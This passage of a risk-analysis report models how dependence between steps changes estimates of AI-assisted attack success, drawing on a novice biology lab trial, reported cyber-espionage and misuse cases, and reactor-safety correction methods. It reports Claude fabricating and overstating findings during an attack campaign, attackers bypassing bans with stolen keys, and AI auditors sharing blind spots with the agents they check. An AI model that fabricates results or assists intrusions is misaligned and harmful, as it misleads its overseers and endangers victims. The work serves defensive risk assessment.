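If all two-hour tasks were equally difficult, the chance of succeeding in both runs would be 0.41², or 0.168. The success rate for a single run of a four-hour task is also 0.328, from (0.9^4 + 0.1^4) ÷ 2. The two rates match because, when the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, succeeding at it twice is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate for two runs is higher than the rate for one run at double the length, the risk rises during a task, and if it is lower, the risk falls.

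On METR's data, this kind of comparison suggests a rising risk. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one run. With a constant risk, it would be four times shorter. Zhao calculates the implied value of 1/k, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6. An anonymous paper that Zhao describes as concurrent work also obtained values of k above 1. Analysts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the risk within a task from the same data, depending on whether they allow for differences in difficulty.

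Both readings rely on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. The 24-step version of each chain was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs (87%), but in only 573 of 800 long runs (72%). Accuracy on the shared steps was also lower in the long version in three further experiments, including one on a model from a different developer. Most of the drop in Qwen3-8B's accuracy seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, rather than from the request for more answers.

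The second half of the 48-step runs was also much harder than the first. The share of runs that got all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than if the risk of error had stayed constant. This result doesn't require any assumption about how short and long tasks compare, but it applies only to that model and that kind of arithmetic.

A model may do worse at a step in the middle of a long attack than in a separate test of that step, which would make the product of the separate success rates too high an estimate for the whole attack. A shared cause that makes the steps positively dependent has the opposite effect, making the product too low. The two effects could cancel out, so a comparison of whole attacks with the product could show no gap even if the steps were positively dependent.

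Differences in difficulty between attacks also affect the estimate. If an analyst doesn't know how difficult an attack is, success at the early steps suggests that it is one of the easier ones, which makes success at the later steps more likely.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Earlier results can also change what an agent does next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so the test measured only how well they carried out the plan. The models were more likely to make mistakes when the preceding text contained their own errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering were less affected.

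This doesn't lower the chance of completing a chain if one error ends the attempt, since later errors then make no difference. It matters when an attempt can survive some errors. Suppose a task has three steps, an agent has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step, and the attempt fails only after two mistakes. If mistakes are independent, the attempt fails 2.8% of the time. If the first mistake raises the chance of a mistake at each later step to 30%, it fails 7.8% of the time. The chance of making no mistakes is 73% in both cases, so an analyst who recorded only whether the agent made any mistakes would miss the difference.

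Sinha and colleagues also point out that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error, and raising its accuracy to 99.5% extends that to 138 steps. So slow progress on single-step tests can accompany rapid progress on whole tasks, even when steps are independent.

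*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models repeat a success, using 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four similar ones. Given several tries, the 18 models could solve nearly all of them, but their answers were often inconsistent when Kelly and colleagues repeated a question or changed it slightly. So the errors were not confined to a few questions that a model always got wrong. The inconsistency was greatest in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning helped little. Few of the questions resemble a step in an attack.

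Agents' results are more consistent on METR's harder tasks. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Agents could do some tasks and not others. An attacker who fails at a step would then gain less from trying again with the same model than if the runs were independent, because repeated tries are alternative routes that tend to fail together.

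Single-try accuracy therefore overestimates an attacker's chance of completing a step if the attacker must get many similar actions right in a row. It underestimates that chance if the attacker can retry and can tell which result is correct.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In most misuse scenarios, a person does at least some of the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of whether language models help novices in a physical laboratory. The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were small, short or both. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

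A statistician randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off. Staff gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for achieving it. Assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

The five tasks used harmless materials. Three of them (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed the core of a model workflow for making a virus. The main question was how many people would complete all three.

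| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The group with language models did better at four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the whole sequence. None of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The strongest result was for cell culture, where participants with language models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with language models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant.

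Multiplying the three core success rates gives 2.0% for the group with language models and 1.2% for the other group. The observed rates were 2.7 and 5.5 times higher. Much of that gap comes from the rules of the trial, which required participants to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. The success rate for virus production is calculated over everyone in the group, so it already includes the chance of passing cell culture, and multiplying by the cell culture rate counts that chance twice.

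Cloning and virus production allow a better comparison, because people could try either one without succeeding at the other. Hong and colleagues' figures imply that 14 people in the internet group succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production. If the two were unrelated, about 1.7 people would have succeeded at both, but five did. In the group with language models, 12 succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production. About 2.2 would have succeeded at both if the two were unrelated, but four did. Chance alone would produce an overlap at least this large about 1% of the time in the internet group and 14% of the time in the language model group.

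Success at one task tended to go with success at the other. Attendance may explain part of this, because the trial counted people who left early as failing the tasks they had not completed. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the expected number with both successes rises from 3.8 to 4.4, still about half the observed nine. Participants' skill and effort are another likely cause. Hong and colleagues found that statistical models that gave each participant their own skill level predicted results much better than models that treated everyone alike, although the rule about cell culture and the people who dropped out probably account for some of that improvement.

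Hong and colleagues allowed for dependence between tasks when they planned the trial. They assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% for the three tasks in the internet group, which multiply to 13%. They also assumed a correlation of 0.4 between cell culture and virus production, which raised the expected completion rate to 18.8%. The actual completion rate was about a third of that, mainly because cloning and virus production were much harder than they had expected. Errors in the assumed success rates mattered more here than the treatment of dependence.

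### Whether the help lasted to the end

The participants with language models got further through the tasks. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. Cloning was part of the core sequence, so participants who failed it could not complete the sequence, even if they did better on other steps.

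How much help seems to have carried over from one task to the next depends on who is counted. Among all participants, people with language models succeeded at virus production 1.5 times as often as people without them. Among only those who had succeeded at cell culture, the rates were 26% with language models and 21% without, a ratio of 1.2. Much of the apparent help with virus production therefore came from more people reaching that task. The second comparison could understate the help, because language models may have helped less skilled people pass cell culture, which would lower the language-model group's later success rate.

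If cloning and virus production were independent, an analyst would have expected the completion rate with language models to be 1.3 times the rate without them. The observed ratio was 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling. If language models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

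Combining results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Their estimate for the core sequence was 1.3. These figures make a very large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but a modest effect remains plausible. The trial also can't show whether AI strengthens the dependence between steps. The excess of people who succeeded at both cloning and virus production was smaller with language models than without them, but this comparison is based on nine people in total.

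Hands-on work was only one of the obstacles. Cell culture requires careful manual technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, yet it had the highest success rate of the core tasks and the clearest benefit from language models. Cloning depended more on choosing the right genetic sequences and materials, and the models often gave wrong answers about these. Participants with language models requested materials sooner than the others, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

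Text seemed to be a poor substitute for a demonstration. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any language model, and 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image for analysis. People who used the models more did not succeed at cell culture significantly more often. A novice may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, which would limit how much even a knowledgeable model could help.

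The trial made some parts of the work easier than they would be outside it. Staff supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine their results into one continuous project, so a mistake in cloning could not spoil the virus production that followed. On the other hand, later models may make fewer errors with sequences, and people may have become better at using them, so a forecast for current models needs new data on both.

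*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study of novices on computer-based biology tasks, which involve no manual work. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Most of the second group completed only one task each. Their results can help estimate how much AI improves success at a given task, but not whether the people who succeed at one task also succeed at the next.

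## Reported misuse in which one model served several steps

In a laboratory test, the testers use the same model at every step of each attempt, but real attackers choose their own tools. If attackers use AI only to write malware, a more capable model raises the chance of success at that step without adding any correlation with the other steps. If one model does most of the work at every step, its capability can affect the chance of success at all of them.

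### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack of the second kind. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labeled GTG-1002. The group ran many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against several targets at once.

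| Phase | Claude's part | Human part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Nearly all | General direction |
| Finding and testing weaknesses | Nearly all | Approved the move to a real attack |
| Collecting passwords and moving through the network | Nearly all | Reviewed the passwords and approved access to sensitive systems |
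| Collecting and sorting data | Nearly all | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | All | None |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. These figures measure labor, not how much the model contributed to success. The same operators chose the targets and approved each escalation, so most of the phases also depended on their judgment.

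The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the success rate was 13–17%. This rate doesn't show whether the steps were dependent, because Anthropic doesn't report where the other 25 or so attempts stopped. The attempts also shared a model, tools and a team, so they were not independent trials.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A weakness like this can affect several phases of an attack, so it is a shared cause of failure. It also makes the model's notes an unreliable record of which steps succeeded.

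Outside experts questioned how much the model had done. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reported that many people in the cybersecurity industry were underwhelmed and found AI's role unclear. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, critics thought Anthropic had played down the human contribution, and some suspected the claims were marketing. One critic in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* asked why the models would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time when everyone else has so much trouble with them.

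The critics mostly disputed the model's autonomy, but a model that only gave advice at every step could still be a shared cause of the steps' outcomes. If the operators did more than Anthropic believes, however, their own skill probably explains more of the success, and a more capable model would improve their chances less.

### What the account mapping shows about each attacker

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, covers many more attackers in less detail. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found 13,873 actions and 482 techniques across the accounts combined, spanning all 14 ATT&CK tactics.

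Guru and colleagues report that the median account used 16 techniques, but they don't report how many tactics each account used. Together, the accounts used 32 different techniques for a single tactic, evading defenses, so an account with 16 techniques could in principle have used only that tactic.

Fréchet bounds limit how many accounts could have used Claude for several tactics. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of accounts used Claude to help evade defenses and 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, which is a different tactic. These percentages add up to 153.4%, so at least 53.4% of accounts must have done both. They also found that 55.9% used Claude to collect data from compromised computers, a third tactic. Between 9.3% and 55.9% of accounts must therefore have used it for all three.

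Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. So for any attack that requires lateral movement, at most 6.5% of the accounts used Claude at every step. The other attackers may have done the later steps themselves, used another model, or never got that far.

GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Several accounts that Anthropic rated as low-risk used more than 30, and across all accounts the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because it had the model carry out one stage after another, which a count of techniques doesn't capture.

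Even a full count of tactics per account would not give the number per attack, because one account might work on several unrelated attacks and one attack might involve several accounts. The data also record what users asked the model to do, but not whether it worked. Guru and colleagues chose accounts that had enough detail to classify, so heavy Claude users are probably overrepresented.

### Later reports from developers and governments

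Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes more attackers who used AI throughout an operation. In one case, a suspected Russian espionage group used AI to do reconnaissance, break in, steal data and keep its access. In another, a single French-speaking activist used Claude in a campaign against European political parties, media and related organizations. The activist tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14.

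Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. People still selected targets and reviewed results, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. Greater autonomy made attacks faster and cheaper, but not necessarily more harmful.

Google has seen the same pattern with its own model, Gemini. Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* describes a China-based group that relied heavily on Gemini throughout its attacks. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, November 2026) reports that Google found attackers using multi-agent frameworks to speed up multi-stage intrusions. These frameworks coordinate many AI agents, which may all run on one model or on several.

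Other attackers divide the work between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of attackers who appeared to use more than one. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that users of a group of Chinese-language accounts had ChatGPT help plan automated phishing that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that it and Anthropic had separately caught the same attacker. Dividing the work makes the steps depend less on any one model's weaknesses, but their chances of success can still be correlated if models from different companies improve together.

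Government agencies hear from victims, so they can learn of attacks that no AI developer has noticed. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked increase in these attacks since September. The attackers combined multi-agent frameworks built for authorized security testing with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these frameworks.

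The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited, and said their frameworks gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The frameworks worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although future versions may be quieter. This is evidence that AI can improve several parts of an attack together, but the NCSC gave no success rates for separate steps. Victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used the same one throughout.

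On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Because the change was recent, success rates estimated from incidents in early 2026 may already be out of date.

### Why published cases are a biased sample

Each developer sees only how people use its own models, so an attacker who uses three companies' models may look like a minor user to each. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group's attack program. Google is confident that the group created it with AI, though probably not with Gemini. Google inferred this from the program's code, which doesn't show what else the group used AI for.

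Developers also know mainly about the users they catch, and they may be more likely to catch those who use a model for many steps. Suppose 900 attackers use a company's model for one step of a five-step attack and 100 use it for all five. If the company has an independent 10% chance of catching an attacker at each step that uses the model, it catches 90 of the first group and about 41 of the second. Attackers who use the model for all five steps are 10% of the total but 31% of those caught.

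The two biases work in opposite directions. The first makes the activity of attackers who spread their work across companies look narrower than it is, while the second overstates how common it is to use one model throughout an attack. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which effect is larger.

Missing failures cause a different problem. If the records contain only completed attacks, every step has a 100% success rate, and the data can't show whether the steps are dependent. Records that contain some failures can also be misleading. Suppose 100 attackers each try two independent steps, with a 20% chance of success at each. Four succeed at both, 32 succeed at exactly one, and 64 fail at both. If nobody notices the 64, the records show 36 attackers, of whom 20, or 56%, succeeded at each step. The plain product of the two rates is 31%, but only four of the 36, or 11%, succeeded at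 both.

In this example, independent steps look negatively dependent because the attackers who failed at both are missing from the data. Their absence could also hide real positive dependence. An analyst should therefore be wary of calculating a correlation between steps from published incidents, even if there were many more.

Developers do report some failed attempts at misuse. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and never succeeded. But Anthropic can report such failures only when it has noticed the attacker. Information about successes can be just as weak. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the main evidence that a dating scam was making thousands of dollars a day is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not verify.

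To estimate dependence between steps, researchers would need records of whole attempts, including failed ones, with the model used and the result at each step. Developers and victims each hold part of this information. Combining their records would help, but would still leave out attackers who used a private model and failed before reaching the victim's network.

### The shared model as a weak point

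If an attacker relies on one model, an account ban or a service outage can stop every remaining step at once, much as one fire at Browns Ferry disabled several cooling systems. Using the model for more of the attack also gives the developer more activity to examine. Anthropic says it eventually detected GTG-1002's campaign because the activity was sustained. Success at an early step can therefore make later steps harder, as the alarm did in the earlier example, because it prolongs the activity that the developer can detect.

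Sharing a model can also help the attacker, since a single bypass of its safeguards can open every step.

A ban may come too late to prevent harm. Anthropic investigated GTG-1002 for ten days and banned accounts as it found them, but the group had already broken into some organizations. Evidence suggested that the group had given other teams its continuing access to those organizations, and those teams would not necessarily need Claude. Claude had also kept detailed notes on each attack, which allowed operators to resume after an interruption. Similar notes could let attackers continue with a different model.

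Attackers can also replace a banned account. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, for a month. Another group used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks while attacking others. Google describes middlemen and automated systems that supply attackers with new accounts. In these cases a ban on one account only delays the attack, and the developer has to find and block the whole supply of accounts and keys.

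Anthropic found one reseller that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their passwords. An attacker who bought access there would not know which model performed each step, and an analyst who relied on the attacker's description would also misidentify the model.

A refusal by one model doesn't necessarily stop an operation either. OpenAI reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later messages suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider operation ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers.

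Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't see what users do with their copies or ban them, and an outage at the company doesn't interrupt an attack. A failure of the attacker's own computers could still stop every step, but the attacker can keep spare copies of the model elsewhere. The model's capability remains a shared cause of success at all the steps it serves. An analyst can include the chance of a ban when estimating the risk from a hosted model, but not when attackers can switch to an open-weight model good enough for the remaining steps.

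## Dependence corrections applied to one example

Analysts can't derive a correlation between the steps of an attack from published incidents, so to allow for dependence they have to choose a method and a parameter value. For five steps that each have a marginal probability of 20%, the methods below give totals from 0.00066 to 0.033, all above the 0.00032 obtained by multiplying the five probabilities. The calculations are original to this comparison and use illustrative parameters, so none of the totals is an estimate of a real risk.

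### Five equal steps

| Method | Working | Chance that all five succeed | Multiple of the plain product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 0.2^5 | 0.00032 | 1 |
| Geometric mean from the Reactor Safety Study | √(0.00032 × 0.2) | 0.0080 | 25 |
| Beta-style term, β = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.2 + (0.9 × 0.2)^5 | 0.020 | 63 |
| THERP, low dependence | 0.2 × 0.24^4 | 0.00066 | 2.1 |
| THERP, moderate dependence | 0.2 × 0.314^4 | 0.0020 | 6.1 |
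| THERP, high dependence | 0.2 × 0.6^4 | 0.026 | 81 |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | average of p(M)^5, explained below | 0.024 | 75 |
| Two-level capability variable | 0.1 × 0.8^5 + 0.9 × 0.1333^5 | 0.033 | 103 |

Four of the methods give between 0.020 and 0.033, but this agreement comes from the choice of parameters. With a β of 0.01 the beta-style term gives 0.0023, and with a β of 0.5 it gives 0.10.

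Two methods tuned to agree for one number of steps can disagree for another. A β of about 0.16 reproduces the two-level variable's result for five steps, but for two steps the same β gives 0.061, while the two-level variable gives 0.08. An analyst who adds or removes a step would therefore have to choose β again.

The methods also differ in what the analyst must supply.

| Method | What it assumes | What the analyst must supply | Whether it suits steps that differ |
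|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | The answer lies midway, on a logarithmic scale, between independence and complete dependence | Only the marginal probabilities | Partly: it accepts unequal probabilities but treats every step as linked |
| Beta-style term | The shared cause makes every step succeed or has no effect | β | Only after adaptation |
| THERP levels | Each step depends only on the one before it | A level for each pair of successive steps | Partly: the levels can vary, but the order of the steps can change the answer |
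| Gaussian copula | A bell-curve score lies behind each step, and the scores are correlated | One correlation, or one for each pair of steps | Yes |
| Two-level variable | The steps are independent once capability is known | The chance of high capability, and each step's chance of success at each level | Yes |

### How the Gaussian copula works

Under Sklar's theorem, which Perrier cites, any joint distribution can be split into its marginal distributions and a copula, the function that joins them. An analyst can therefore keep the 20% probability for each step and choose the dependence between steps separately.

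For steps that either succeed or fail, the Gaussian version is easiest to picture with hidden scores. Each step has a score that follows a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The step succeeds if its score is above 0.842, which happens 20% of the time. The score has a part that all the steps share, M, and a part specific to the step, E:

score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × E

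M and E are independent and follow standard bell curves, so the correlation between any two steps' scores is ρ. If M has the value m, each step succeeds with probability:

p(m) = Φ([√ρ × m − 0.842] ÷ √(1 − ρ))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve value is below x. The steps are independent once M is known, so the chance that all five succeed is p(m)^5. With ρ at 0.5, the chances are:

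| Value of M | Chance at each step | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4% | less than one in a billion |
| 0 | 12% | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.014 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.84 |

Averaging p(m)^5 over the bell curve for M gives 0.0239. About half of this comes from the 2.3% of attempts in which M is above 2. So the copula also contains a hidden shared variable, but its levels are continuous and the analyst doesn't have to name them.

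The correlation between scores differs from the correlation between outcomes. A ρ of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.29 between the successes of two steps. In the hidden-capability example, the successes have a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. An analyst who used 0.25 as ρ in the formula would get 0.0059 instead of 0.018. Chen warns of this mistake, which affected an earlier version of the same study of 67 language models. It made the observed rate at which all the models failed together look 32 times higher than the Gaussian model predicted, when the rate was about 2.5 times higher.

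A copula can match the correlation between every pair of steps and still give the wrong total. With a ρ of 0.44, the copula matches every pair in the hidden-capability example, but its total is 0.018, a little over half the correct 0.033. The earlier example has the same correlation between pairs but a correct total of 0.0051, so the same copula's total is 3.5 times too high.

Changing the type of copula may not help. The Clayton copula links outcomes more strongly at one extreme, but when matched to the same pairs it gives 0.017, almost the same as the Gaussian. Chen found a similar result with real data, where a Clayton copula predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.6% of the math problems, half the observed rate. Chen attributes the gap to a shared cause that makes every model fail at once.

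Reliability engineers have the same difficulty with the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares models of 30-component systems, all with the same beta factor for pairs. In the most heavily stressed case, the average number of components that failed in the first failure event ranged from 1.9 to 15 across these models.

### How an explicit shared variable works

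The analyst can include the shared cause in the calculation instead of choosing a correlation. As in the hidden-capability example, the analyst multiplies the step probabilities within each level of that cause, then averages the two products.

Sometimes the analyst already has a marginal probability for a step and wants to keep it. If w is the chance of high capability, p the marginal probability and h the chance of success when capability is high, the chance at low capability must be:

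(p − w × h) ÷ (1 − w)

In the five-step example, a step's chance of success when capability is not high is (0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8) ÷ 0.9, or 0.1333. A negative result would mean the estimates are inconsistent. For instance, if capability is high 10% of the time, a step with a marginal probability of 2% can't have a 50% chance of success at high capability, because that case alone would add 5% to the marginal probability.

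The parameters correspond to things people can investigate. Testing a particular AI model can inform estimates of the chance of success at one level, and forecasting which models attackers will use can inform estimates of the chance of each level. A correlation of 0.5 between hidden scores is much harder to check. Bui and colleagues similarly criticize the usual reactor parameters for not readily distinguishing physical, maintenance and organizational causes of joint failure.

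The analyst may need more than one variable. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a cyberattack whose risk depends jointly on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's vulnerability. If each has two levels, the analyst has eight combinations to consider. A variable can also have more than two levels, and it can raise the chance of success at one step while lowering it at another.

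### When one step is different

Suppose that AI drives four of the steps, each with a marginal probability of 0.2, and that the fifth has a marginal probability of 0.02 and is unrelated to AI. It might depend on money or physical access. The plain product is:

0.2^4 × 0.02 = 0.000032

With the two-level variable, the analyst applies capability to the four related steps only:

(0.1 × 0.8^4 + 0.9 × 0.1333^4) × 0.02 = 0.0412 × 0.02 = 0.00082

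The plain product is about 26 times too low. The fifth step greatly reduces the total risk, but not the error from treating the other four as independent.

The beta-style term needs more care here than in the equal case, where the shared cause had a probability of β × 0.2. The fifth step must also succeed whenever that cause occurs, so the cause can't be more likely than the fifth step's total chance of success, 0.02. A β of 0.2 would give the cause a probability of 0.04 and put the joint chance at twice its upper limit. Even a β of 0.1 would give 0.02, so the fifth step could never succeed for any other reason.

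One repair is to base the shared cause on the hardest step:

0.1 × 0.02 + (0.2 − 0.002)^4 × (0.02 − 0.002) = 0.0020

This value is possible, but it still depends on the assumption that a cause that makes the AI-driven steps succeed can also make the unrelated step succeed. A better correction is to apply the beta-style term only to the four related steps and then multiply by 0.02, which gives 0.00042. Reactor analysts likewise apply the beta factor within a group of similar components, which Rausand calls a common cause component group.

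The same choice affects every method:

| Method | All five steps treated as linked | Only the four AI-driven steps linked |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.00080 | 0.00036 |
| Beta-style term, β = 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.00042 |
| THERP, low | 0.000066 or 0.00019 | 0.000055 |
| THERP, moderate | 0.00020 or 0.00099 | 0.00012 |
| THERP, high | 0.0026 or 0.022 | 0.00086 |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | 0.0062 | 0.00066 |
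| Two-level variable | 0.0041 | 0.00082 |

The THERP formulas give two figures in the middle column because the result depends on the order of the steps. The lower figure applies if the hard step comes first, and the higher one applies if it comes anywhere else. At high dependence, the higher figure is 0.022, which is impossible because it exceeds 0.02. The geometric mean for all five steps, 0.00080, is close to the two-level result of 0.00082 only by coincidence, because the method doesn't distinguish the unrelated step from the rest.

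For the two-level variable, the middle column assumes that the fifth step has a 10% chance of success at high capability and a 1.1% chance at low capability. The total is then five times what it would be if the fifth step did not depend on capability. So whether AI helps with the hardest step can matter more than which correction the analyst uses for the other steps.

### How dependence changes the value of safeguards

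An analyst who leaves out dependence can misjudge how much a safeguard reduces the risk, as well as the total probability. If a developer or government could remove the high-capability state from the original example, so that every attempt had low capability, the total would fall about 780-fold, from 0.0328 to 0.000042. Each step's marginal probability would fall only from 0.2 to 0.1333, so an analyst using the plain product would calculate a reduction of only about 8-fold (1.5^5 = 7.6).

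Other measures produce different errors:

| Measure | Reduction with the two-level variable | Reduction calculated from the plain product |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the high-capability state | 780-fold | 7.6-fold |
| Halve the chance of high capability, from 10% to 5% | 2.0-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Make every low-capability attempt fail | 0.1% | 98-fold |
| Halve the chance of success at one step, at both levels | 2-fold | 2-fold |

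The third row is the most worrying. The defense stops every low-capability attacker but doesn't affect high-capability attempts, which account for nearly all the risk. It still lowers each marginal probability from 0.2 to 0.08, so it looks excellent if the analyst tests the steps one at a time. A measure that works equally well at both levels, such as a check that halves every attacker's chance of success at one step, reduces both totals by the same proportion.

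The 780-fold figure depends on the steps being independent in the low-capability attempts that remain, but the attackers' own skill could still link them. Suppose that 10% of these attempts come from skilled attackers with a 60% chance of success at each step, while the rest have an 8.1% chance. The average chance per step at low capability is still 13.33%, and the total risk rises only from 0.033 to 0.040. But removing the high-capability state now leaves a risk of 0.0078, a reduction of about 5-fold instead of 780-fold.

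In that case the plain product would slightly overstate the measure's benefit. A second shared cause that adds only a fifth to the total can therefore greatly change the value of a safeguard. An analyst comparing safeguards needs to look for causes that would still link the steps with each safeguard in place.

### Published uses of common-cause parameters

Three searches of the preprint literature found no paper that applied a beta factor, or another common-cause parameter from reactor safety, to the steps of an AI misuse scenario. The searches may have missed unpublished work and papers that use different terms.

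The nearest case is *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), which uses the beta factor to describe how an AI auditor can miss the same faults as the AI agent it checks. The two may share a model, tools or safeguards, and any shared component can make both miss a fault. The beta factor is the fraction of the auditor's misses that come from these shared causes.

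In Ghanem and Al-Bander's main illustration, the shared fraction is 90% for an auditor from the same model family, and an internal team has a 60% chance of reporting what it finds. The audit then reveals only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They chose the 90% and the 60% and did not measure them, so these values can't be carried over to an attack.

In the biological misuse model of Anterola and colleagues, the fixed skill level is close to an explicit shared variable. They say that a mature cyber model should use an attack tree or causal graph to represent links between whole types of attack, such as when stolen passwords later make ransomware possible.

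### A procedure for analysts

The order of work matters because a correction applied to the wrong inputs can count the same dependence twice. As in reactor studies, the causes that the analyst can identify come first, and a general parameter covers only those that remain:

1. Check whether the inputs are already conditional. If each probability takes all the earlier successes into account, multiply them and stop.
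2. Name the shared causes. These could include the AI model, a way around its safeguards, the attacker's skill and the target's defenses. Note which steps each cause affects and in which direction.
3. Condition on those causes. Estimate each step's chance of success at each level of each cause, multiply within each combination of levels, and average the results using the probability of each combination.
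4. Estimate what remains. Look for links that would persist even if the named causes were known, and apply a correction only to the steps they affect.
5. Report a range, along with the parameters that produce its two ends.

For the first check, the analyst needs the exact question that each expert answered. In their pilot study of a cyber intrusion, Murray and colleagues defined the probability of each step as conditional on completing the previous ones. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, also conditions each factor on the preceding events and requires assessors to disclose dependencies and shared-cause failures. If some inputs are conditional and others come from separate skills tests, the analyst has to put them on the same basis before multiplying.

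Experiments can help with the second and fourth items. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened this dependence. Choosing the two models from different companies made no significant further difference. The tasks weren't attacks, but an analyst could use the same design to find out how much of the dependence between two steps comes from sharing a model.

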